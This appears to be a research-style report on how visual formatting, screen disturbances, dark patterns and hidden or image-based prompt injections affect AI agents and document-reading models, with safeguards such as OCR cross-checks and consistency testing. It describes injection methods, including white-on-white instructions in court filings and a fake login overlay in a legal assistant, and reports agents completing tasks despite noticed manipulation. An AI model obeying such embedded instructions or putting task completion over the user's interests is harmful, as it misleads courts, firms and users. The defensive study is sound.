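*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested complete agents on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with and without 42 kinds of everyday disturbance. Most of the seven agents used GPT-5.5, while Claude Computer Use, Anthropic's agent, used Claude Opus 4.8. An agent had three attempts at each task, with at most ten steps per attempt, and passed if at least one succeeded. This makes passing easier than it would be in a business that runs each task once. For example, an agent that succeeds in 40% of single attempts would pass about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³) if the attempts were independent.

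Every agent completed fewer tasks with the disturbances. The completion rate of the best agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. Wu and colleagues sorted the disturbances into four groups and measured the loss as a share of the tasks the agents had passed on clean screens.

| Group | Example | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Delays and interruptions | 35.3% |
| Logical | Misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% |
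| Behavioural | Controls that respond in unexpected ways | 23.1% |
| Visual | Low-contrast text, small type, cookie banners | 16.0% |

The visual group includes changes that alter only a page's appearance, such as its font, line spacing or text colour, and changes that cover part of the page, such as a consent banner or an autoplaying video. The 16.0% therefore measures more than sensitivity to presentation. The individual results suggest that covering or adding content causes larger losses than changing appearance. A combined blur and greyscale filter and a washed-out night mode caused almost no loss, while embedding another page in a window on the screen caused a loss of 100%.

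Visual disturbances also changed the agents' routes more than any other group, even though they caused the smallest loss. The team counted the steps that had to be replaced, removed or added to turn the clean run into the disturbed one, then divided by the length of the clean run. The result for visual disturbances was 1.15, which means there were more changes than original steps. Two runs on the same clean page would also differ somewhat, and this comparison doesn't subtract that variation. But if the disturbances caused much of the difference, a test that checks only whether the agent finished would miss extra clicks, any of which could have side effects.

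The share of runs without an unsafe action also fell, from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use. This drop can't be attributed to changes in appearance alone, because some of the disturbances imitate deceptive designs such as fake search bars, and reaching a simulated page with a hijacking notice counted as unsafe.

The agents receive different inputs, so comparing their results is also a first check on whether interface structure helps. The table covers all disturbances, including non-visual ones.

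| Agent | What the model receives | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenManus (web) | Text from its tools, no screenshot | 13.8% |
| Self-Operating Computer (web) | Screenshot | 16.6% |
| WebVoyager (web) | Screenshot with marked elements, and their text | 42.9% |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | Screenshot, recognised text and icons | 35.8% |
| AppAgent (phone) | Screenshot with labels, and a list of elements | 78.6% |

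The agent without screenshots had the smallest loss, but the agent with the largest loss also received a list of elements. Under visual disturbances alone, three agents that choose screen coordinates, including Claude Computer Use, lost relatively little, while AppAgent and Browser-Use, which choose elements from a list, lost more. If structured input reliably protected agents from changes in appearance, the agents that choose from a list should have lost less.

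One possible reason is that a banner or embedded page adds its own elements to the list, and the list may not show that they cover the button underneath. If so, the list would protect an agent from a new colour but not from a pop-up. The seven agents also differ in how they plan, remember and recover from errors, and Wu and colleagues treat the link between design and robustness as exploratory. The phone results rest on few tasks. Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent each passed 14 of 35 on clean screens, but with disturbances Mobile-Agent-E passed nine and AppAgent three. A fairer test would run the same agent on the same screens with and without the list of elements.

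The benchmark covers websites and apps for activities such as search, news, shopping and travel. It includes no accounting software or plant control screens, where colour and position may carry more meaning than on a news page.

### The same task on different people's screens

An agent that passes its tests on one employee's account may fail on another's because the accounts contain different content. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) invented ten users and filled ten phone apps with posts, chats, songs and meetings to suit each one, while keeping the apps' layout and controls the same. Six agents, which received only screenshots, then attempted 1,200 tasks, such as opening a particular chat or liking a video.

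Average success ranged from 43.8% for one user to 53.1% for another. Half of the tasks had the same target for every user, and on those the gap between users was 6.9 percentage points. That gap could be chance, since ten users with 360 results each would differ by about 8 points from best to worst if every result were a coin toss. The comparison is rough, because the tasks aren't coin tosses and the results aren't fully independent, but it leaves little reason to think that some users' screens are much harder in general.

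Consistency on individual tasks matters more to a company than the overall success rate. UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded in 48.5% of attempts, but only 22.5% of task types worked for all ten users. If a company tried every task type on one typical account and kept those that succeeded, more than half of those it kept would fail for at least one of the ten users. Consistency was harder to achieve on some task types because the target was different for each user.

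Park and colleagues also divided each task into smaller goals. The agents reached about 12 points fewer of these goals on screens with personal content than on screens that look the same for everyone. This gap is partly due to the type of step, because personal content mostly appears in lists, where the agent has to find one item among many, while the shared screens often require only a tap on a menu or tab. But lists of similar items did sometimes cause the agent to open an item with a similar title instead of scrolling further to the right one, even when the instruction gave the exact title.

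Training reduced the problem for one model. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on successful demonstrations raised its average success rate from 47.5% to 55.1%, but lowered the share of task types that worked for every user from 22.5% to 20.0%. The team then rewarded the model for reaching goals on personalised screens, comparing its results across pairs of users. This raised average success to 64.5% and the share that worked for every user to 27.5%. The ten test users were not included in this training, but the team chose the training tasks using earlier results from them, so the gain may be smaller for entirely new users and tasks.

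These screens differ in their words and pictures, so the study doesn't measure style invariance. In an office, two employees may have different invoices in the list as well as different browser settings, so the effects it found would add to those of zoom and colour.

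## Documents and interfaces designed to mislead

A seller, a job applicant or a party to a lawsuit may deliberately design a page to get a particular decision, whereas a browser set to 70% zoom would mislead a payment agent only by accident.

Misleading documents and interfaces can use emphasis, for example by making the expensive option large and bright and the cheap one small and grey. If the emphasis changes the model's decision when the words stay the same, the model has failed the test of style invariance.

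Someone who designs a misleading document or interface can also add text that the model reads but human readers overlook because it is tiny, faint or stored in the file without being visible on the page. This changes the text, so a different decision is not a failure of style invariance. If the model follows the added text as an instruction, this is an obedience failure.

Attackers can also alter an image's pixels in a pattern that contains no text. They often do this to photographs, which may have no words to preserve. On a page of text, the changes leave the words legible, but attackers calculate them to affect a model. An ordinary formatting test would not find them because it only covers the normal range of fonts and colours.

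Of the three, only emphasis clearly meets the strict condition that the text is unchanged and rendered normally. The other two threaten the same decision pipelines because they arrive in the same files and screenshots and can cause the same wrong payment.

### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they didn't intend, such as buying insurance because the box for it was already ticked. Some dark patterns rely only on emphasis, while others use confusing wording, hide a cost or set a default.

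*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents with a task on each of 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites. Every site contained one dark pattern. Four agents used general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and controlled the browser with the open-source tool Browser Use. The other two were commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use.

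All six agents resisted emotional appeals, claims that a product was scarce or popular, and visual emphasis on one option. On the site with a pre-ticked box for sharing data, all four general-purpose agents left the box ticked, while Operator and Claude Computer Use stopped to ask the user.

No agent's written reasoning identified more than six of the 16 designs as manipulative, so most of the successes probably weren't deliberate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did notice a duplicate item in its shopping cart but checked out anyway. Tang and colleagues conclude that the agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. The duplicate item is consistent with this, but the evidence is thin because their results give only one outcome per agent and site, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

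*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025, used a browser extension to add 123 manipulative designs to live pages on 55 real websites. Five agents and 29 people attempted 313 tasks written to lead them through these designs. Of the 29 people, 25 believed that the designs belonged to the websites.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which people and three of the agents avoided the design. Both Claude agents use Claude Sonnet 4, but the Browser Use version also receives a list of the page's elements.

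| Design | People | GPT-5, Browser Use | Claude, Browser Use | Claude, screenshots only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the unwanted option | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Guilt-inducing wording | 85.3 | 93.9 | 87.5 | 97.1 |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86.2 | 100.0 | 93.1 | 65.5 |
| Advertisement disguised as a normal button | 60.0 | 69.0 | 46.7 | 83.9 |
| Confusing wording | 46.7 | 42.9 | 52.3 | 34.1 |
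| Preselected option | 44.1 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 18.8 |
| Hidden information | 17.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| All nine types | 67.5 | 68.3 | 66.0 | 62.4 |

Emphasis was the least effective design in *SusBench*, whereas in the earlier web-page experiment a coloured background more than doubled one agent's click rate. The tasks probably explain the difference. In *SusBench*, the user had asked for something specific and the page emphasised an extra offer, so the agent had a good reason to decline it. In the web-page experiment, the agent had to pick the best of several items, many of which may have been acceptable. A supplier whose product is about as good as its competitors' may therefore gain more from emphasis than a shop that tries to add an unwanted subscription.

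The low scores for hidden information partly reflect how Guo and colleagues defined success. In their published example, the page contains a line that reveals an extra fee when clicked, and anyone who never clicks it counts as misled, even a buyer who didn't care about the fee. Some of the preselection results may have a similar problem, because one sample task tells the agent to keep all other options at their defaults. If a preselected extra appeared in that task, an agent that left it selected would have been following instructions.

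Comparing the two Claude agents gives a rough test of whether a list of page elements helps. The list seems to have helped with pop-ups, probably because it included close buttons that were hard to see. It seems to have hurt with disguised advertisements, where Browser Use sometimes drew a box around the fake button but left the small "Advertisement" label outside it. These differences are only suggestive. The two agents also use different software, and after correction for multiple comparisons, no single design showed a statistically significant difference between any two agents or between an agent and people.

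In *SusBench*, OpenAI's agent often stopped to ask for permission, and Guo and colleagues had another model automatically answer "yes" so that the tasks could continue. This removed a protection that had mattered in the mock sites. The agent avoided preselected options in only 24.1% of cases. A company that automatically approves such requests to save time would remove the same protection.

### People supervising an agent

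Tang and colleagues also asked 22 people to do eight of the study's tasks alone and supervise Operator on the other eight. They supervised by watching recordings, which they could pause. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

In the agent-only tests, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. For each group, the table shows how often people avoided each design, in per cent.

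| Design | What Operator did by itself | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked box | Asked | 33.3 | 80.0 |
| Trick question | Asked | 45.5 | 81.8 |
| Forced disclosure | Asked | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Hidden information | Asked | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | Asked | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| Average of the other 11 | Avoided the design | 89.9 | 98.4 |

Nearly all the failures under supervision were on the five sites where Operator had asked for a decision when it ran unsupervised. If it also asked in the recordings, the problem was the person's answer. Tang and colleagues observed that people almost always examined and confirmed an action when the agent asked them to. A request for approval therefore didn't guarantee that the person would notice what was wrong.

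Tang and colleagues' figures show that, when supervising, people fell for misleading designs less often on 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often on four and more often on two, although they claim an improvement on 14. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the fall from 40.0% to 25.0% on registration could be due to chance. The gains on pre-ticked boxes and trick questions are larger and more convincing.

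Supervision helped partly because people ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. People in the experiment lost nothing by ending a task, but an employee who has to place an order by the end of the day might be more willing to let the agent continue.

People supervising the agent also paid less attention to the rest of the page. Some looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed manipulative claims about the others. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons. In 66% of answers about supervised tasks, people reported noticing nothing manipulative, compared with 59% when they worked alone. This small difference doesn't necessarily mean they became less observant, because people have less reason to notice a trap when the agent avoids it.

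The experiment compares people who had Operator's help with people who worked alone. It doesn't show how much safer a supervisor makes Operator, because an unattended agent that stops for user input and receives none does no harm, though it leaves the task unfinished.

### Instructions inside images

A typographic attack uses words in an image to change what a model does. The technique dates to at least 2021, when Goh and colleagues showed that text added to a picture could make CLIP ignore the rest of the picture.

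Prompt injection through an image works only if the model can read the text in the image and follows it. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, tested how type size and image quality affect whether such attacks succeed. They sent four models 1,000 requests for harmful content, first as typed text and then as images of black type on white. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each model complied. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

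| Input | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |
| Image, 20-pixel type | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| Image, 6-pixel type | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| Image, 20-pixel type, heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |

Attack success rose steeply as type size increased to about 10 pixels and then levelled off, which suggests that legibility was the main limit at small sizes. The earlier point about higher resolution applies here. When scanned at 150 dots per inch, 4-point type is about 8 pixels high, but the default resizing for older Claude models would shrink it to about 6 pixels, and most attacks in this test failed at that size.

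These rates don't estimate how often an invoice could hijack a payment system. The typed prompt told the models to follow the instructions in the image, whereas a business would ask for a supplier's name or a total. The requests were also harmful enough that a well-trained model should refuse them, and the team had turned off the guardrails on the three commercial models. A request to favour one supplier would be much less obviously harmful, so a model might be more likely to follow it.

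Small differences between conditions are unreliable. Balakrishnan and colleagues report results for the unaltered 20-pixel images twice, with rates of 48.2% and 43.4% for Qwen3-VL. They suggest that a grey background slightly helps the attack on GPT-4o, but the rise from 6.0% to 8.1% is about as large as the difference between that model's two rates for the unaltered images (6.0% and 7.7%).

Rotating the text by 30 degrees had a larger effect, cutting the rate from 74.5% to 37.7% for Mistral and from 18.0% to 8.3% for Claude. Balakrishnan and colleagues nonetheless describe Claude as one of the less affected models. GPT-4o's rate barely changed.

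The team also looked for a way to predict which images would work. They used separate models that turn images and text into vectors in a shared space, as CLIP does, scaled each vector to length 1, and measured the distance between them:

d = ‖u(image) − u(text)‖

A distance of 0 means the two vectors are identical. Across the 12 type sizes, success rates tended to be higher when the distance was shorter, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. Most of this pattern probably comes from the smallest sizes. With one of the vector models, the distance kept falling from 1.155 at 12 pixels to 1.090 at 28, while Mistral's success rate stayed at about 75%. The distance therefore seems to measure mainly how legible the text is. By itself, it would be a poor way to detect misleading documents, because a clearly printed legitimate invoice would also have a short distance.

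*Prompt Injection Attacks on Vision Language Models in Oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) reports 594 attacks using medical images on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. All four models were susceptible. Some of the attacks used instructions that human observers would not easily notice in the images, and the attackers did not need access to the models' internal parameters. The models date from 2024, so the study is better evidence that such attacks can work than of how often they would work on current models.

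### Two legible layers of type

People can also read text that a model misses. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) used 300 images in which two phrases occupy the same space. At each position, thin, sharp outlines form one letter and soft shading forms another. Ten people and six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, tried to transcribe both phrases at two image sizes. The table gives the percentage they transcribed exactly.

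| Reader | Outlined phrase, 512 × 512 pixels | Shaded phrase, 512 × 512 pixels | Outlined phrase, 64 × 64 pixels | Shaded phrase, 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7 | 96.3 | 0 | 98.7 |
| Models | 80.3 to 99.7 | 0 to 1.0 | 0 | 93.7 to 100 |

Shrinking the image removed the thin outlines, and the models then read the phrase they had missed. The models could therefore recognise the shaded letters, but not when sharp outlines covered them. A system that resizes its input could return a different phrase for the same file without warning.

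Telling the models that there were two phrases, and how to look for the second, hardly helped. With this prompt, Gemini 3.6 Flash returned an average of 1.87 phrases per large image but transcribed the shaded phrase exactly only 0.7% of the time. The models sometimes recognised a few letters and guessed the rest, but more often returned a phrase unrelated to the shaded one. Telling a model to expect a second piece of text can therefore cause it to invent one.

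The score for people may be somewhat high because they saw both sizes, and reading the shaded phrase in a small image would have made it easier to recognise in the large one. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that stamps and watermarks could cause similar problems, but they tested only one decorative font. The method has an obvious weakness as a means of deception, because a person can see both phrases and may ask why a document contains them.

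### Pixel changes without text

A pixel perturbation is a set of small changes to many pixels, calculated to alter a model's output. It can work even when each change is too slight for a person to notice, because the vision encoder adds up the effects of many changes.

A patch of 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 588 numbers. Suppose that changing any of them slightly moves one entry of the patch's vector up or down by the same small amount. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and their typical combined effect is √588 ≈ 24 times that amount. If someone chooses the changes so that they all move the entry in the same direction, the combined effect is 588 times that amount, about 24 times the typical random effect. Real encoders are more complicated, but this is why carefully chosen noise can affect a model when ordinary scanner noise does not.

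An attacker needs the target model or a similar one to calculate which changes to make. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that other researchers have used CLIP's vectors to construct attacks. Resizing, JPEG compression or printing could destroy the pattern before it reaches the model.

Some attacks alter an image's pixels to hide a message. İncidelen and colleagues cite Pathade (2025), who hid instructions in images so that people couldn't detect them but models could read and follow them. Unlike white letters on a white page, these instructions are part of the image itself, so removing a PDF's text layer would not remove them.

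### Hidden text in court filings

The method in the 2026 court cases was much simpler. In July, a man representing himself in a Connecticut civil case filed a motion that contained tiny white text on a white page. The text instructed any AI model reviewing the document to agree with him and to work towards reversing a clerk's decision.

No model read the plaintiff's hidden instruction. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports the judge's statement that the court does not use AI to review filings and that the hidden text did not affect any ruling. The news site 404 Media reports that a person working at the court found the text.

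The man then hid more messages in later filings, including two on the morning of his hearing. According to the judge's account, reproduced in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, the man said he had wanted to audit the court's AI systems and had added the later messages as a joke. The judge didn't find this credible. In his decision of 6 August, he wrote that "the wrong lies in the attempt" and compared the hidden text to a private message to the court that the other side could not see.

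He withdrew the man's permission to file electronically, so the man must file any further documents on paper. This also blocks text hidden in white letters, because the letters do not show on a white printed page and a scan of that page does not contain them.

The AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026) gives a translation of a court notice about a labour case in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará. Galileu, an AI tool that Brazilian labour courts use, detected hidden instructions in the petition that opened the case, alerted the user and kept the passage from being processed. The judge then examined the text himself before deciding what to do.

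OAB-MT, a state branch of the Brazilian bar association, describes the text as white on a white background and gives the claim's value as R$842,500.87. The court fined the two lawyers 10% of that value, about R$84,000 or US$16,000, and referred them to the bar, according to a law firm's comparison of the cases published on Mondaq.

The hidden text instructed an AI system to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents. Since the defendant normally contests a petition, the main target may have been software that the defendant's lawyers used to draft a reply, even though the court's tool caught the attack. The Connecticut judge similarly wrote that hidden text could mislead an AI tool used by any reader of a filing.

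The notice comes from the court whose technology staff developed Galileu. It describes one success and doesn't show how many hidden instructions the tool misses. Another Brazilian labour court, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, found a command written in white text on a white background at the end of an appeal. It imposed a fine and ordered disciplinary and criminal inquiries.

White-on-white text reaches a model only if the pipeline extracts the file's text layer, but people can also overlook visible text. CIJMG's *O Fenômeno do Prompt Oculto como Nova Modalidade de Litigância de Má-Fé* (2026), a warning to judges from an advisory centre of the Minas Gerais courts, also lists captions, references and the ends of long documents as places where prompts can be hidden. Text in those places would also reach a model that receives only images of the pages.

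The harm depends on what the software can do with the model's output. The comparison on Mondaq also describes a December 2025 test of Vincent, a legal assistant made by vLex. Security researchers hid text in a document, and when Vincent processed it, a fake login page appeared over the chat window. Anything the user typed there would have gone to the attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

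### What an attacker has to control

The law firm Melo & Alcântara's *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais* (2026) points out that the person who produces a document controls everything in it before filing, while the other side and the court normally look only at the visible page. Suppliers and job applicants have the same advantage over the companies that receive their files. The table shows how much control the sender has in each kind of manipulation.

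| Manipulation | What the attacker must control | What a supplier or applicant already controls |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis in a document or product photo | Its design | All of it |
| Invisible characters in a file | The file, and a pipeline that extracts its stored text | The file |
| Small or faint instructions on a page | The page, and an image clear enough for the model to read | The page, and the image if they send one |
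| Dark pattern on a website | The site's design | The site if they own it, otherwise only their own listing |
| Calculated pixel pattern | The pixels that reach the model, and a similar model to calculate with | The image they upload |
| Instruction in a medical scan | The image before the hospital's model receives it | Normally nothing |

Using emphasis to mislead a model requires the least control and carries the least legal risk. A supplier who prints the total in bold or photographs a chair in good light has done nothing unusual, and a company would struggle to prove that the supplier meant to mislead. Hidden instructions are harder to excuse. The Connecticut judge treated the man's hiding of his message as evidence of malicious purpose.

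Emphasis is more limited than an injected instruction. It can make a model more likely to choose one of several similar products, but is unlikely to make it approve an invoice with no matching order. An attacker can inject an instruction to approve such an invoice, but this works only if the model reads and follows the instruction and no other check stops the payment.

An attacker who can try many companies doesn't need a high success rate. Suppose an applicant sends the same file to 60 employers, and each has an independent 5% chance of using a system that follows the file's hidden text. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%. If several employers use the same screening product, their results will not be independent, and one file may work on all of them or none.

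Attackers can also test a file on a public model before sending it. As with the edited product photos, a file that works on one model may work on others, though one that succeeds in a public chat app may fail in a pipeline with a different prompt.

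## Safeguards, testing and legal duties

A company has little control over what suppliers and applicants send, but it decides how each file is processed before it reaches the model and what happens to the model's answer. A check that catches misread digits may not catch a poor decision based on correctly read text, or an answer that follows instructions printed on the page. The table compares the main safeguards by the failures they catch, based on how each safeguard works rather than on trials of particular products.

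| Safeguard | Misreading | Misjudging because of formatting | Obeying text in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rendering | No | Yes, for the formatting it removes | No |
| Comparing the model's transcript with OCR | Yes, unless both make the same error | No | No |
| Comparing the text layer with OCR of the page | No | No | Hidden text only |
| Rerunning the decision on extracted text | Sometimes | Yes | No |
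| Comparing decisions on several renderings | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Training the model to decline | If the model notices the damage | No | No |
| Matching amounts with the firm's own records | Yes | No | Yes, for payments |
| Human review | If the reviewer reads the page | If the reviewer decides independently | Visible text only |

### Standard rendering

Ide and colleagues suggested restyling text to a standard look before the model receives it. A program would extract the words and redraw them in black, in one font, on a white background. This would remove color, such as the green of the word "excellent", but any extraction error would also appear in the new image. A firm that has already extracted the words could send them to the model as text instead. Redrawing them is mainly worthwhile when the layout matters, as in a table.

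A greyscale filter needs no extraction, but it removes only the hue. A standard conversion formula turns the strongest green in the AIST experiments into a grey of 0.587 × 136 ≈ 80 on the 0-to-255 scale, while black text stays at 0. The green word would still be lighter than the surrounding text, so the filter might not help if the model responds to emphasis. Turning all text black would remove that difference, but it would also remove the red that marks a loss in some accounts.

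Restyling misleading text also does little to protect a model from it. *QuISE* (2026) tested this on 600 question-picture pairs, with misleading text added to each picture. Some changes affected only the added text's appearance, through blur, lower contrast, a new font, rotation or a smaller size. Others altered or removed its meaning, for example by replacing "pen" with "object" or deleting the word. Changing the meaning protected the model better, but a company reading invoices can rarely do this because it needs the words.

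For product photos, the image normalisation tested in *Visual Persuasion* reduced the advantage of edited pictures without removing it.

### Two readings of the same amount

A firm can have a separate OCR program read each amount and send any disagreement to a clerk. Suppose the VLM gets 1% of amounts wrong and the OCR program 2%, independently, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong amount one time in ten. The share of amounts that the check flags is

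0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.9 ≈ 0.030

and the share that passes with an error is

0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00002

The clerk checks about 3% of amounts, and 0.002% are wrong but accepted without a check. For every 10,000 amounts, the clerk checks 298, which takes about five hours at a minute each. In 198 of those, the VLM was right and only the OCR program was wrong, so the clerk may get used to approving the VLM's reading.

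The result depends heavily on the assumption that the VLM and the OCR program make errors independently. Suppose instead that the overall error rates stay at 1% and 2%, but a fifth of the VLM's errors come from damage, such as a stamp over half of an 8, that makes the OCR program return the same wrong amount.

| Case | Amounts flagged per 10,000 | Wrong amounts passed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 0 | 100 |
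| Independent errors | 298 | 0.2 |
| A fifth of the VLM's errors shared | 258 | 20 |

The number of wrong amounts that pass rises a hundredfold, while the number of flags falls. A manager who watched only the flags would think the system had improved.

Checking a model's answer against a PDF's stored text can miss errors in that text, because the large vendors give their models both the stored text and the page image. The model may repeat an error from the stored text, and the comparison would then show no mismatch. A firm can avoid this by sending the model only the page image.

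Checking a document's content can catch errors that two readings of it share. If the Xerox fault turns a 65 into an 85 in a list of costs, the costs no longer add up to the total. A program can also compare the total with the purchase order and stop an invoice that has no matching order, even if the model followed an instruction to approve it. A ranking of job candidates has no such record to check against.

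Software can compare the text layer with OCR of the visible page and flag any sentence that appears only in the layer, such as the white text in the court filings, without having to recognise it as an instruction. This check would miss an instruction in small but legible type, because it would appear in both.

### Rerunning the decision

Comparing transcripts can't catch misjudgement, because both transcripts may be correct. To catch it, the firm has to run the decision twice, once on the image and once on the extracted text, and compare the results.

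This check will flag many cases in which colour and font played no part. GPT-5-mini answered about 9% of the exam questions in REST differently depending on whether they were presented as text, as an image or as a mix of both. If a firm's results varied as often between image and text, it would have to review about 930 of every 10,000 decisions.

The text version is sometimes worse than the image. GPT-5.2 scored 28 points lower on maths problems when it worked from its own transcript, and plain text would show a struck-out guarantee as if it were still in force. A person should therefore resolve conflicts between the text and the image, instead of the system always using the text.

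Running the decision on several renderings has a similar use. Suppose a yes-or-no decision is wrong on 5% of renderings. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over three renderings would be wrong in

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

of cases, and the three would disagree in about 14%. But if the same 5% of documents caused an error in every rendering, the vote would still be wrong 5% of the time and there would be no disagreements to review. The *WildDoc* photographs, where errors clustered on particular questions, suggest that real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. The firm also pays for three runs instead of one.

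### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to different renderings. One way is to add a penalty to the usual training loss. If s is a text with the correct answer y, and r and r′ are two renderings of it, the total loss is

L(r(s), y) + λ · D(p(· | r(s)), p(· | r′(s)))

Here L measures how far the answer is from y, p gives the probabilities of the possible answers, D measures how much those probabilities differ between the renderings, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The loss needs the accuracy term because a model can be consistent and still wrong. Both renderings must also contain the same meaningful marks, such as strikethroughs, or the model will learn to ignore them.

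Related training has had mixed results. Self-distillation nearly closed the gap between a model's performance on typed and pictured maths problems, while training on restyled and zoomed web pages did not make an agent's clicks more accurate. A developer should therefore test the trained model on kinds of formatting absent from the training data.

### Letting the model decline

When a model declines to read a difficult page, the page goes to a person. Training has taught some models to leave gaps for illegible characters or to reject blank images, but it also made some decline valid images. Declining helps more when the errors are concentrated in the cases the model declines. For example, if a model would make 100 errors in 10,000 amounts, declining 500 amounts at random would avoid only about 5 of those errors.

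| Errors among the 500 declined | Errors left in the other 9,500 | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (declining at random) | 95 | 1.00% |
| 60 | 40 | 0.42% |
| 90 | 10 | 0.11% |

The clerk has to read 500 amounts in every case, so a vendor's claim that its model "knows when to ask" means little without the share of amounts the model declines and its error rate on the rest.

Letting a model decline to answer is most likely to help when parts of a document are blurred or missing. It will probably catch fewer of the changed names that Gardella and colleagues found in clearly legible text, because a model is less likely to decline when the text is clear. It also does little to prevent misjudgement, since a model may be confident in a verdict caused by a green word.

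### Human review

Most of these checks end with human review, and reviewers may miss things too, as some of the people supervising Operator did. A reviewer checking for misjudgement should decide before seeing the model's answer, because it could influence them. Software can also show the reviewer any hidden text in the file.

A firm should also have someone check a random sample of the unflagged cases, since shared errors never cause a flag. The sample has to be large. In the example with 20 wrong amounts among about 9,740 unflagged ones, a sample of 500 would contain one wrong amount on average, and about 36% of samples that size would contain none.

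### Suppressing written words in the encoder

Some researchers have tried to reduce the influence of misleading words by changing the vision encoder. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, a paper from July 2026, targeted attention heads, the parts of an encoder that determine how much the vector for one patch draws on the others. Some heads mainly carry information about written words. The method finds these heads and cuts them off:

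1. Take 1,280 ordinary photographs and add words at the edges, so that the patches containing text are known.
2. For each head in the last fifth of the encoder's layers, pick random directions in the space of its output. For each direction, calculate how much more attention to patch j would change the head's output for patch i. This is Aᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Fᵢ), where Aᵢⱼ is the attention that i pays to j, Vⱼ is what patch j contributes along the direction, and Fᵢ is the head's total output along it.
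3. Average the positive values over the text patches (T) and over the other patches (R), and give the head the score T/(T + R). A score near 1 means that it responds mainly to words.
4. Select the heads whose score stands out from the others in their layer.
5. Stop the selected heads from passing information from the patches to the vector that summarises the image.

The method needs no retraining, and finding the heads took at most 46 seconds per encoder on one high-end graphics processor. The table gives averages over five CLIP encoders, in per cent.

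| Test images | Object correct, before | Object correct, after | Written word chosen, before | Written word chosen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed real and synthetic attacks | 55.1 | 71.7 | 38.0 | 17.4 |
| Objects with sticky notes, 171 images | 51.3 | 78.7 | 47.5 | 20.9 |
| Objects with sticky notes, 110 images | 54.8 | 74.7 | 38.2 | 16.5 |
| Photographs with signs and other text edited in | 57.7 | 77.0 | 34.0 | 10.1 |

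Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 81.5% to 81.0%. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports an even larger effect from a related method, which reduced the success rate of attacks on image classification from about 39% to 2.8% when the added text was large and 1.6% when it was small. Accuracy on ordinary images fell modestly.

Most of the benefit disappeared when Liu and colleagues applied their method to complete VLMs. Across seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, accuracy on questions about attacked pictures rose by between 0.01 and 1.73 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, went from 70.1% to 71.7%. Liu and colleagues describe these gains as "substantial" in their abstract, which is hard to defend. The benefit may have shrunk because the language model in these systems receives all the visual tokens instead of a single summary vector, so the text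 in the picture can reach it by other routes.

The method is also poorly suited to most document work because it suppresses the words that a system such as an invoice reader has to read. Liu and colleagues did not test how it affects document reading. It might suit a shopping system that should assess a chair regardless of a "best seller" sticker in the photo. The user needs access to the encoder, which rules out closed models, and the method does not address the colour or font of words that the model is supposed to read.

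### A style-invariance test

A firm can measure the effect of formatting on its own system without seeing inside the model:

1. Write down which formatting carries meaning in this type of document. Then choose changes that should not matter, such as another font, a slightly lower scan resolution or a different text colour.
2. Take a random sample of real documents. Add a separate set of close cases, because a small influence can change those most easily, and report its results separately.
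3. Render each document several ways, changing one thing at a time. A bare scan allows changes in resolution, contrast or compression, but a new font requires the original file. Have a person confirm that every version is legible and keeps the meaningful marks.
4. Run the original image twice and each new version once, with the prompt and settings of the live system.
5. For each kind of change, count the documents whose decision differs from the first run. Count the differences between the two identical runs in the same way.
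6. Compare the results with a threshold set before the test.
7. Repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the image resizing changes.

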